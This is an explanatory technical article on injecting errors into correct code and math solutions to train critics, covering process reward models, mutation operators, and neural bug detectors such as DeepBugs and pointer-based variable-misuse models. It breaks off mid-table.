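# Automated and model-generated error injection for training critics

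## What critics are and why their training needs known errors

A critic is a model that reads a solution to a problem, such as a program or a mathematical derivation, and reports whether, where or why it is wrong. Developers use critics to choose among candidate answers and to supply rewards when they train other models. Critics also help people review work that is hard to check unaided. To train a critic, developers need many solutions with known errors, which are slow and expensive to get from people. In error injection, a program or a language model instead inserts errors into correct work and records them.

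### What a critic produces

A critic may return only a verdict, but most of those discussed below return a score for each step, the location of an error, or a written critique.

A process reward model (PRM) is a critic that scores each step of a reasoning solution for correctness. In the design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, the model reads the problem and the solution up to step $t$ and outputs a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1. (Their "generative" PRMs first write a critique of the step and then derive the score from it.) Training needs a label $y_t$ for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and minimises the cross-entropy

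$$-\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right],$$

which is small when $r_t$ is near 1 on the correct steps and near 0 on the wrong ones. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution, so a program that compares final answers can label its training data. No such program exists for the individual steps of an ordinary written solution, and this is why PRM data costs so much.

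A location is the number of the earliest wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests critics on 3,400 mathematical solutions. For each one, the critic must return the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The test covers only the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the following lines may be valid algebra but use the wrong number. A PRM can also locate errors, given a score threshold. For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the location.

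A written critique explains the fault in prose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a code critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to quote passages of an answer and comment on each. In one sample, code that should open files only inside a directory named /safedir checks whether the file's path begins with that name. A file in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, and CriticGPT described this flaw in its comment.

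### Where labelled errors come from

The direct method is to pay people to find natural errors, which are errors that a programmer or a model made without being asked to. The standard example is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Finding errors is hard even for qualified people. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and added annotators, up to five per solution, until three agreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. In Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, which has Olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that were kept.

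McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, mostly Python. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then ranked their own explanation together with three model-written critiques of the altered code, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings to judge the quality of critiques.

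Knowing the bug in advance helps contractors rank critiques well. Without a reference bug, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, or may overlook a serious fault that every critique missed. Many unmodified answers also have little wrong with them. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often when they had a reference bug, and that critics trained only on unmodified answers did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The second finding comes from automated grading by GPT-4, without human evaluation. The method takes a lot of skilled labor. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around fifty minutes to review a single answer. The team saw training models to plant the bugs as a natural next step, partly because such bugs might be closer to those that models make on their own.

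Rollout labelling scores a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer, and needs neither human markers nor planted errors. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after the step being labelled, had a second model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and compared each final answer with the known one. The hard label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 otherwise, and the soft label is the fraction that are right. Three correct completions out of eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

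A promising position and a correct step are different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step and the wrong answer from a right one. Hard labels are especially vulnerable to lucky recoveries. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled correct with four independent completions and a 57% chance with eight. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

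Harder problems probably make this worse, because a correct final answer is then weaker evidence that the steps are correct. Among solutions with correct final answers, the ProcessBench annotators found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still describes rollout labels as often noisy and highly sensitive to the model that does the sampling. Developers can also ask a strong language model to judge each step, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on the accuracy of the judge.

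Marking and rollouts both start from a solution of unknown quality and search it for errors. An injector (the program or model that inserts the error) starts from a correct solution, so its operator already knows where the error is. The usual reason for injecting errors is cost. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, wanted labels that showed what kind of error each step contained as well as whether it contained one, which would have been even more expensive to get from people. They had a language model write wrong steps into correct solutions, and so expanded a sample of 800 problems from each of two datasets to 12,000 instances.

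### Injection as a formal operation

Let $x$ be a correct solution. An injector maps it to

$$I(x) = (x', \ell, k, r),$$

where $x'$ is the flawed solution, $\ell$ the location of the planted error, $k$ its kind, and $r$ the inverse change, so that $r(x') = x$. The inverse change is the repair. One injection therefore supplies training data for finding an error and for fixing it, and the untouched $x$ can serve as an example with no error at all.

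In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) apply a rewrite rule $\rho$ at location $\ell$ of a program $s$ to produce the buggy program $s[\rho]_\ell$. The detector receives only the buggy program and must predict the pair $\langle \ell, \rho^{-1} \rangle$, which is the location of the bug and the rule that reverses it. If $\rho$ replaced >= with !=, the correct prediction is to change != back to >= at $\ell$. Software testers have long made similar edits deliberately, a practice called mutation testing.

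The definition also applies to arithmetic. Suppose a customer buys 14 pens at 3 each, uses a coupon worth 5, and pays with a 50 note. How much change is due?

| Line | Correct solution | Error in line 2 only | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of the pens | 14 × 3 = 42 | 14 × 3 = 42 | 14 × 3 = 42 |
| 2. After the coupon | 42 − 5 = 37 | 42 − 5 = 38 | 42 − 5 = 38 |
| 3. Change from 50 | 50 − 37 = 13 | 50 − 37 = 13 | 50 − 38 = 12 |
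| 4. Answer | 13 | 13 | 12 |

The injector records $\ell$ = line 2 and $k$ = calculation error for both flawed versions. If the error is only in line 2, changing 38 back to 37 repairs it. That flawed version still reaches the right final answer, but its line 3 uses a 37 that appears nowhere above it, so a critic could learn to detect that mismatch without checking the subtraction. Carrying the error forward removes the mismatch and makes the final answer wrong, as a natural slip usually would, but the repair must then also restore lines 3 and 4. Line 2 is the first-error position in both versions because it is the earliest step that does not follow from what precedes it.

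The same line can contain different kinds of error. If line 2 read "42 − 6 = 36", the subtraction would be correct but the coupon would have the wrong value. Li and colleagues call this a context inconsistency, one of six kinds of error in their scheme.

Language models can make changes that no fixed rule covers. *Tricky²* (2026) prompted GPT-5 and a smaller open model to insert exactly one bug from a set list of kinds and return the altered file with the bug's kind and character positions. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it receives the fixed file and learns to output the edit that brings the bug back.

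In all these cases, the only certain part of the record is the change itself, which anyone can recover by comparing $x'$ with $x$. The change may not be an error. For example, replacing `<` with `<=` has no effect if the two values are never equal. A language model can also mislabel the kind of bug it inserted or insert two by accident.

### From correct source to natural errors

A full pipeline begins with a correct source $x$. If $x$ already contains an unnoticed error before the injected one, the recorded first-error position will be wrong. Developers then inject errors and discard changes that broke nothing or broke something other than what was intended. The remaining records become a training signal, such as step labels or a reference critique. Finally, developers test the trained critic on natural errors.

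They cannot skip that test, since planted errors may differ from natural ones in ways that a critic can exploit. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than the errors models make unprompted. Simple automatic edits, by contrast, seem easier to catch than real bugs. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve language models review modules in Verilog, a hardware description language, and compared real bugs with one-edit planted bugs on the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. These were general models working from a prompt, so the result shows that such edits are easier to spot, but not how well a critic trained on them would do.

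### How researchers score critics

Mahmud's main test has 114 designs, each in a buggy and a correct version. GPT-4.1, an older model, flagged 112 of the buggy versions and 67 of the correct ones.

- Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the critic flags: 112/114, or 98.2%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct solutions that it flags: 67/114, or 58.8%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 112/(112 + 67), or 62.6%.

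Precision depends on how common bugs are, so a test set that is half buggy gives a higher figure than one where bugs are rarer. If one module in ten were buggy and each model still caught bugs and wrongly flagged correct modules at the same rates, GPT-4.1's precision would fall to about 16%. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 110 of the bugs and wrongly flagged only 2 correct modules, so its precision would still be about 86%.

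A critic can also flag buggy code without correctly identifying the bug. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules in Mahmud's test but correctly explained only 41% of them. To catch this, a grader has to know what the bug is. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors whether each critique mentioned the recorded bug, and separately whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to mention the recorded bug more often, but also to contain more invented bugs and nitpicks.

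For locations the usual measure is the ProcessBench F1 score. Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions on which the critic names exactly the right first step, and $b$ the share of correct solutions on which it reports no error. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, rather than of precision and recall as is usual, so a critic that approves everything gets zero. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K had $a$ = 53.1% and $b$ = 95.3% on grade-school problems, which gives an F1 of 68.2, compared with a plain average of 74.2.

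Best-of-N measures usefulness more indirectly. A model samples N solutions to each problem, the critic picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of picks with the right final answer. With a PRM, the evaluator must first choose how to combine the step scores, and this can change which solution is picked. For example, one solution might have step scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55, and another 0.7 for all three steps. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score, which favours the second solution. Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores, which favours the first (0.50 against 0.34).

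Best-of-N also gives a critic limited room to show its quality. With eight samples per problem, Zhang and colleagues averaged 66.2% across seven benchmarks by taking the most common answer, and picking a correct answer whenever one of the samples had it would have reached 74.7%. Best-of-N also doesn't penalise a critic for approving a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, whereas ProcessBench counts this as a miss.

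## Mutation operators as a source of flawed code

Mutation testing is a way to judge a program's test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change made according to a rule called a mutation operator. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite "kills" it. A mutant that survives points to behaviour that the tests don't check. The suite's score is the share of mutants it kills, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program.

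Take a function that decides whether a theatre has room for a group:

```python
def can_book(seats, taken, group):
    free = max(seats - taken, 0)
    return group <= free
```

Suppose there are two tests, both with ten seats, six of them taken. A group of three should get in and a group of five should not. Changing `<=` to `<` produces a mutant that passes both tests, because it goes wrong only when the group exactly fills the free seats. A tester who sees the mutant survive would add a test with a group of four.

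Developers now use the same idea to train coding models. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a reward for tests that catch faulty variants of a model's own patch. In its worked example, the patch changes eleven lines and has eight faulty variants. A test that only confirms that the reported error is gone catches at most one variant and receives almost no reward.

### The two founding assumptions

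Killing mutants is useful only if the same tests also catch real bugs. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states two assumptions behind the expectation that they will. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a program $P$ written by a competent programmer is either correct or "close" to a correct program. Let $\Phi$ be the set of programs close to $P$. Suppose that $P$ gives the right answer on every test in a set $D$, and that every program in $\Phi$ that isn't equivalent to $P$ differs from it on some test in $D$. Then, under the hypothesis, $P$ must be correct. If it were wrong, $\Phi$ would contain a correct program that differs from $P$ on some test in $D$, which is impossible because both give the right answer on every test in $D$.

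$\Phi$ is usually far too large to check, so testers use a small subset of it, the mutants. This relies on the second assumption, the coupling effect. According to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones.

Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which are programs that map combinations of yes/no conditions to actions. Each mutant changes one "don't care" entry to yes or no. If no two rules in a table have the same actions, tests that exercise every rule and kill all the non-equivalent mutants also expose any other table with the same conditions and actions that behaves differently. A table with ten conditions and eight rules has at most 160 mutants, so 160 tests are enough, although there are 1,024 possible inputs. The guarantee fails if rules can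 share the same actions. Budd and colleagues give two such tables that agree on eight tests, which kill every mutant of the first table, but differ on another input.

For ordinary programs, both assumptions are empirical claims. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) reports that several rigorous studies support the coupling effect. The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is much less settled. One early study the paper reviews classed about 20% of bugs as simple, and another classed about 85%.

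### From mutants to labelled examples

*DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) compares training a bug detector on mutants with mutation testing. In both, a tool makes a small change to the code, a detection system must distinguish the mutant from the original, and the misses show where the system needs to improve. A tester responds to a miss by writing a new test, while a developer trains the detector on the missed mutant.

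Realism probably matters more for training than for testing. A test suite runs the program and compares outputs, so its results don't depend on whether the mutant looks like something a person would write. But a detector that reads the code can learn to spot odd-looking edits instead of bugs. Richter and Wehrheim give an example from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, in which the programmer wrote `p1` instead of `p2`. An operator that picks a replacement at random from the variables in the snippet has less than a 15% chance of choosing `p1`, and many of the alternatives don't have the right type.

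To generate such examples systematically, Allamanis and colleagues define their operators on the program's syntax tree, in which each node is a part of the code such as a statement, an expression or a name. A rewrite rule is a pair $\rho = (m_\rho, t_\rho)$. The matching function $m_\rho$ takes a subtree and returns true if the rule applies there, and the transformation $t_\rho$ returns the changed subtree. Given a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$ and a program $s$, the possible mutants correspond to the pairs

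$$R_s = \{\langle \ell, \rho\rangle : \rho \in \mathcal{R},\ m_\rho(s_{|\ell}) = \text{true}\},$$

where $s_{|\ell}$ is the subtree at location $\ell$. For instance, one rule might match any comparison that uses `<=` and change the operator to `<`. The label for each mutant is again its location and the inverse rule.

Their Python implementation has four classes of bug-inducing rule:

- Variable misuse replaces a variable with another one. The replacement must be in scope and already defined at that point. Such bugs make up roughly 13% to 15% of one corpus of simple Java bugs that Allamanis and colleagues cite.
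- Argument swapping exchanges two arguments of a function call. The arguments can be whole expressions as well as single names.
- Wrong operator replaces an arithmetic, comparison or Boolean operator with a compatible one, so `<` can become `>` but not `+`. The class also covers logical and arithmetic negation.
- Wrong literal exchanges `True` and `False`, or replaces one of the integers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with another from that list.

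These constraints prevent many trivial failures, such as a reference to a name that doesn't exist, but they don't guarantee that the mutant behaves differently from the original.

### A worked example

If the arithmetic operators are `+`, `-`, `*` and `/`, and the comparisons are `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`, the four classes give 23 mutants of `can_book`.

| Class | Original code | Possible replacements | Mutants |
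|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | `seats` in line 2 | `taken`, `group` | 2 |
| Variable misuse | `taken` in line 2 | `seats`, `group` | 2 |
| Variable misuse | `group` in line 3 | `seats`, `taken`, `free` | 3 |
| Variable misuse | `free` in line 3 | `seats`, `taken`, `group` | 3 |
| Argument swapping | `max(seats - taken, 0)` | `max(0, seats - taken)` | 1 |
| Wrong operator | `-` in line 2 | `+`, `*`, `/` | 3 |
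| Wrong operator | `<=` in line 3 | `<`, `>`, `>=`, `==`, `!=` | 5 |
| Wrong literal | `0` in line 2 | `-2`, `-1`, `1`, `2` | 4 |

The name `free` can't replace `seats` in line 2, because the function only defines `free` once it has evaluated that line. The training record for the mutant with `<` is:

```
input:     def can_book(seats, taken, group):
               free = max(seats - taken, 0)
               return group < free
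location:  line 3, the operator between group and free
kind:      wrong operator
repair:    replace < with <=
```

Three of the 23 mutants would be falsely labeled as bugs, because they behave the same as the original. Swapping the arguments of `max` doesn't change the result for whole numbers, and replacing 0 with −1 or −2 doesn't change it as long as every group has at least one person. The other twenty are usable bugs, which is a lot for a three-line function. Allamanis and colleagues count 63 possible rewrites in one small snippet of their own.

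### Larger rule sets

The four classes leave every statement in its place. *SelfAPR* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) went further, with sixteen rules for training a model that repairs Java programs. Ye and colleagues worked backwards from the repairs the model should learn. To teach the model to insert code, a rule deletes a statement, a block, or the condition around a block. To teach it to delete code, a rule copies an unneeded statement or block from elsewhere in the program. Other rules reorder statements, drop a clause from a Boolean expression, or combine several small changes.

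The rules ran on old versions of the same projects whose later bugs the model had to repair. One of those bugs was in the Closure Compiler, which a programmer fixed in 2013 by adding the clause `requiresLevel.isOn()` to a condition. The 2010 version had a similar condition with the same call, so removing a clause from it gave the model practice at almost exactly this kind of repair. The trained model fixed the 2013 bug.

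Ye and colleagues obtained 1,039,873 flawed samples, about three per line of code, from 17 projects totaling about 327,000 lines. They compiled and tested every sample. About 61% failed to compile, and the rest failed at least one test. They removed only the samples with broken syntax and kept the other compile errors, because errors such as an undefined name teach the model which names it can use where.

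When Ye and colleagues gave SelfAPR's model the location of the fault, it correctly repaired 110 of 818 real bugs in Defects4J. When a separate tool located the fault, it repaired 67. They also wrote a Java version of Allamanis and colleagues' method, with its four rule classes, and ran it on the same projects. This yielded 415,687 samples and a model that repaired 23 bugs when given the location. The rules account for only part of the gap between 110 and 23, because SelfAPR's model also takes the error message from the compiler or test as input, and the other model does not.

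Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used operators to create practice tasks for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Their thirteen rule-based modifications fall into four groups:

- changes to classes, such as removing a method or a parent class;
- changes to control flow, such as exchanging the two branches of an if/else or shuffling lines;
- changes to expressions, such as adding 1 to a constant or swapping operands;
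- removals of loops, conditionals, assignments or error handling.

Before applying a modification, the program checks that the function contains code that the modification can change, such as a loop to remove, and is complex enough to be interesting. It then runs the project's tests and keeps the mutant only if a test that used to pass now fails. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes much the same procedure for several programming languages.

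About 40% of SWE-smith's rule-made candidates broke a test, which left 15,641 bugs with a median of five edited lines. Making a candidate by rule incurs no model fees, while the three methods that used a language model cost between 0.38 and 5.53 cents per candidate. Running the tests therefore accounts for most of the expense of rule-made bugs, and that expense can be large. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a system that shows developers only one mutant per line, partly because evaluating all of them would be prohibitively expensive.

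Cheap, rule-made bugs were surprisingly good training material. Yang and colleagues had a strong model fix bugs of each type, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful solutions per type and tested it on real software issues. The model resolved 8.6% of the issues after training on rule-made bugs, 8.8% after training on bugs from a language model's attempts to rewrite functions from scratch, and 9.2% after training on bugs made by undoing real code changes. The differences among these three results are well within the margins of error, which are nearly two percentage points. Bugs that a language model had inserted on request did worse, at 5.7%. However, the test measures how well a model fixes bugs that someone has already reported, and a critic has to notice the bug in the first place.

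### Mutants as step labels

In *Let's Reward Step by Step*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used mutants to train a process reward model for code. They started from correct solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python problems with tests, and treated each line as a step. They labeled the original lines "positive". They then used an operator to change one line at a time, labeling the changed line "negative" if the program failed its tests and "neutral" if it still passed.

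A neutral label can mean either that a mutation is harmless or that it adds a fault the tests don't catch. In `can_book`, the harmless swap inside `max` and the faulty `<` would both pass the two original tests, so both would be labelled neutral. Adding the test with a group of four would change the label for `<` to negative.

Ma and colleagues used the critic to steer a model as it wrote code, accepting lines that scored positive and backtracking when every candidate was negative. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a separate benchmark, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model rose from 36.6% to 41.5% (about eight more problems), and that of a 13-billion-parameter version rose from 41.5% to 44.5% (about five more). They also tested the critic without the search. When they sampled 100 solutions per problem from another model and discarded every solution with a negative step,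 accuracy rose from 30.1% to 36.7%. Some of what the critic learned therefore carried over to natural errors, though the effect is modest and the problems are easy.

Some later work follows this approach. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes a step-level critic trained on data made by mutating or refactoring single statements, then compiling and running the result. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) applies five fixed rules to reasoning traces that include code. One rule changes a number in the code by 1 or 2 (or by 5% if it is a decimal), reruns the code and records the new output.

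Step-level critics for code are still scarce. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) identifies only two, and neither combines released weights, a declared license and demonstrated step-level scoring on function completion.

### Errors that small edits miss

Stein and colleagues tested directly whether mutation operators can produce real bugs. For each of 471 file changes from bug fixes in five Java projects, they searched for a chain of mutations that would turn the fixed file back into the buggy one. With the eleven default operators of Pitest, a widely used mutation tool, they fully reproduced 14 of the buggy files and could not even partly reproduce 320. Adding five operators that were more flexible, including one that replaces any name with another valid name, raised the number of full reproductions only to 27.

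The main obstacle was code that the buggy version had and the fixed version lacked, especially method calls. To plant such a bug, an operator has to pick a plausible call and a plausible place for it from a practically unlimited number of options. The operators also could not add or remove whole conditional blocks. This makes the deletion rules in SelfAPR and SWE-smith more valuable, since deleting a conditional can reproduce a forgotten check, which is a common kind of bug. SelfAPR also partly addresses the harder problem of inserting extra code by copying statements. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, though, because a detector could presumably learn from a mutant that only resembles a real bug.

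Mutation operators are poorly suited to producing errors in the choice of algorithm. Suppose a program should pay out an amount with as few coins as possible, and the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. A programmer might write a program that always takes the largest coin that fits, which pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. A correct program compares combinations and has a different structure throughout, so no short chain of operator edits would turn it into the flawed one.

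Missing requirements are hard to inject for a similar reason. If the theatre must always hold back two seats for wheelchair users, `can_book` is already wrong without any mutation. An operator could introduce this error only if the original code deducted the two seats. If several functions applied the rule, the operator would have to remove it from all of them.

*BugPilot* (2025) gets closer to errors of this sort by asking a coding agent to add a feature to a working project and recording a bug whenever an existing test fails. These bugs were harder to fix than SWE-smith's for all three models in the comparison, although SWE-smith's include bugs written by language models as well as ones made by rules.

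## Neural bug detectors trained on seeded bugs

*Deep Learning to Find Bugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2017) trained bug detectors using the same kind of small code edits that mutation testing had used for about forty years. Its four detectors found 132 programming mistakes in real JavaScript code. Most learned detectors at the time were trained only on correct code and flagged whatever looked unusual, so their developers had to write filters to separate rare code from wrong code. A few others were trained on buggy examples that people had made and labelled by hand. Seeding bugs made it possible to train a detector on millions of examples of both correct and incorrect code.

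### How DeepBugs works

*DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) describes in detail a later version with three detectors, which look for swapped function arguments, wrong binary operators (such as `<=` where `<` belongs) and wrong operands. All three rely on the names in the code. For example, DeepBugs found the call `setTimeout(delay, fn)` in Angular.js. `setTimeout` takes a function first and a waiting time second, so a person who reads `fn` as short for "function" can see that the programmer swapped them. JavaScript has no declared types that would expose the mistake, and most bug-finding tools ignored names. Google had a tool that used names to find swapped arguments, but it needed hand-written rules, including a list of functions such as `flip` and `transpose` whose arguments programmers swap on purpose.

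DeepBugs has five steps:

1. Extract the code to check. A program goes through each file and collects function calls with at least two arguments, and binary operations. For a call, it records the names of the function, its first two arguments and its parameters, along with the object that the function belongs to. For an operation, it records the operator, the two operands and the kind of code around them, such as a condition or an assignment. It skips a call or operation if it can't extract a name for one of the main parts.
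2. Plant an error in a copy of each record. For calls, this means swapping the two arguments. For operators, it means picking a different one at random, so `i <= length` might become `i % length`. For operands, it means substituting another operand from the same file, so `bits << 2` might become `bits << next`.
3. Turn the names into vectors. Word2Vec, a small neural network, learns to predict each token of the code from the ten tokens before it and the ten after it. This gives every name a list of 200 numbers, and names that occur in similar surroundings, such as `msg` and `message`, get similar lists. DeepBugs keeps only the 10,000 most frequent of about 2.4 million distinct tokens, but these account for over 90% of all occurrences.
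4. Train a classifier. The vectors for one record, joined end to end, go into a network with a single hidden layer, which outputs the probability that the code is wrong. The training target is 0 for original records and 1 for altered ones.
5. Rank warnings on new files. DeepBugs extracts records from unseen code, leaves them unaltered, and sorts them by the classifier's probability.

Pradel and Sen plant each error only in the record, so they never compile or run an altered program. They label every edit "wrong", even a harmless one such as swapping the arguments of `max`, and label the original code "correct" even where it contains a natural bug. They accept this noise because they assume that most existing code is right and that most of their edits break it.

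Pradel and Sen trained the detectors on 100,000 JavaScript files and kept another 50,000 for testing. The training files yielded about 1.5 million examples for the swapped-argument detector and 4.9 million for each of the other two, half of them altered. To measure accuracy, they planted errors in the test files in the same way. The detectors classified between 89% and 95% of the resulting examples correctly.

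When Pradel and Sen replaced the learned vectors with a random vector for each name, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points for swapped arguments, 3.1 for wrong operators and 4.3 for wrong operands. The classifiers presumably learned much of the task from which particular names and operators tend to occur together.

### What 68% precision means

Pradel and Sen also ran the detectors on the 50,000 unmodified test files and inspected the 50 highest-ranked warnings from each detector.

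| Detector | Accuracy on seeded bugs | Real bugs | Code quality problems | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 94.7% | 23 | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong operator | 92.2% | 37 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong operand | 89.1% | 35 | 0 | 15 |

Of the 150 warnings, 102 pointed to a real problem, giving the 68% precision the paper reports. Seven of the 102 were code that worked but was needlessly error-prone, such as a loop with the condition `i !== len` instead of `i < len`. But Pradel and Sen counted a warning as a false positive whenever they were unsure what the programmer had intended. Many of the false positives came from badly chosen names. For instance, DeepBugs flagged `cs[i].width + each` because `each` is an odd name for a number to add to a width, but the code is correct.

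This was good evidence that a detector trained entirely on seeded bugs can find natural ones. But the detector with the highest accuracy on seeded bugs did worst on real code, where more than half of its top warnings were wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain with only 50 warnings per detector, but accuracy on seeded bugs was clearly a poor guide to which detector would be most useful.

The 68% also applies only to the top of the ranking, where the detectors are most confident. With a threshold of 0.5, the three detectors gave 116,941 warnings, or about one for every 196 lines of code. Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 11,292. Pradel and Sen didn't inspect a random sample of the warnings, so the overall precision is unknown, but it is probably far below 68%. The detectors made about 2.7 million checks on unaltered code. If one check in 1,000 had concerned a real bug, and the detectors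 had caught every one, about 2% of the 116,941 warnings would have been correct.

Some later readers missed this distinction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Bug Detection via Context-Based Code Representation Learning and Attention-Based Neural Networks*, cite DeepBugs as having a false positive rate of 32%, meaning that about one reported bug in three is not a true bug. When they ran DeepBugs on a different set of projects, its precision was 25%. They took their labels from bug fixes, so a warning about a bug that nobody had fixed would have counted as wrong. However, they also checked the top 100 warnings for one project version by hand, and 26 were true bugs.

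### Variable misuse as a fill-in-the-blank task

DeepBugs examines one expression at a time, which is often too little context to tell whether a variable is the right one. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced a task that uses much more of the program. The task blanks out one use of a variable, called a slot, and a model must choose the original variable from all those in scope that have a suitable type. A graph neural network, which passes information between related parts of the code, chose correctly 85.5% of the time on C# code.

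This training needs no injector, since the right answer is whatever the programmer wrote. To search for bugs, one blanks each slot in turn and reports a bug if the model gives a different variable a much higher probability. In the open-source database RavenDB, a test fetched an object called `clazz` and checked that it existed, then fetched another called `first` and checked `clazz` again. The model rated `first` as more likely in the second check. Allamanis and colleagues reported the bug, and the project fixed it.

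Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, found several weaknesses in checking slot by slot. The model makes a separate prediction for every slot, and someone has to choose how confident it must be before it reports a bug. In training, the code around the blank is correct, but when the model searches a program with one bug, the code around every slot except the buggy one contains that bug. To measure the effect, Vasic and colleagues planted an error elsewhere in the function and tested how well their own model filled a slot. Its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.2%, or from 88.6% to 80.2% when the planted error was close to the slot.

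### Two pointers and a "no bug" position

Vasic and colleagues instead trained a model to read the whole function once and give the bug's location and repair together. In a variable misuse bug, both the wrong variable and the right one usually appear in the function, so the model can answer by pointing at two tokens, without writing any code.

In the `can_book` function from the previous section, suppose an injector replaces `free` with `seats` in the last line:

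```python
def can_book(seats, taken, group):
    free = max(seats - taken, 0)
    return group <= seats
```

The function now ignores the seats already taken. The location pointer should select `seats` in line 3, and the repair pointer should select `free` in line 2. If the correct variable appears several times, the repair pointer may select any occurrence. For an unaltered function, the location pointer should select index 0, a special position that means "no bug". A single prediction therefore covers whether there is a bug, where it is, and how to fix it.

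Each pointer is a probability distribution over the tokens. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence in order, first turns every token into a vector that reflects the code before it. From these vectors the model computes $p_i$, the probability that token $i$ is the location of the bug, and $q_i$, the probability that token $i$ names the correct variable. If the injector changed the token at position $\ell$, and $R$ is the set of positions where the correct variable appears, training minimises

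$$L = -\log p_\ell - \sum_{j \in R} \log q_j.$$

For an unaltered function, $\ell = 0$ and there is nothing to repair, so only the first term remains. Both $\ell$ and $R$ come from the injector's record.

The training data came from 150,000 public Python files, which the two later studies below also used. For every place where a function reads a variable, Vasic and colleagues made one copy of the function with a randomly chosen wrong variable there and one unaltered copy. Their test set had 12,218 functions, half of them with a seeded bug. The joint model passed 84.5% of the bug-free functions (reported as "true positive", the reverse of the usual meaning) and classified 82.4% of all functions correctly, which implies that it flagged about 80% of the buggy ones. It found the exact location in 71% of the buggy functions, and both the location and the repair in 65.7%.

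Checking slot by slot gave a much worse trade-off. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, this method passed 99.9% of the bug-free functions but located and repaired only 7% of the bugs. With no threshold, it repaired 55.8% of the bugs but passed only 42.2% of the bug-free functions.

### GREAT and CuBERT

The next two detectors kept the two pointers and changed the network that reads the code. Hellendoorn, Maniatis and colleagues (2020) tried to combine the strengths of two designs in *Global Relational Models of Source Code*. A graph neural network follows known relations in the code, such as where a variable last received its value, but information travels only one link per step and may not reach distant parts of the function. A Transformer passes information directly between any two tokens, but must learn the relations itself. Their model, GREAT, is a Transformer with an extra learned term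 for each known relation between two tokens, which changes the attention weight from one to the other.

*Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code* (Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues, 2020) presents CuBERT, a large Transformer that uses no such relations. Kanade and colleagues first trained it on 7.4 million Python files, mainly to fill in hidden tokens, and then on seeded bugs. They removed files from the first stage that closely resembled any in the second.

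The table compares the pointer models on each study's own test set. The third column gives the share of all functions classified correctly as buggy or bug-free, and the last gives the share of buggy functions where both pointers were right.

| Test set | Model | Classification | Location and repair |
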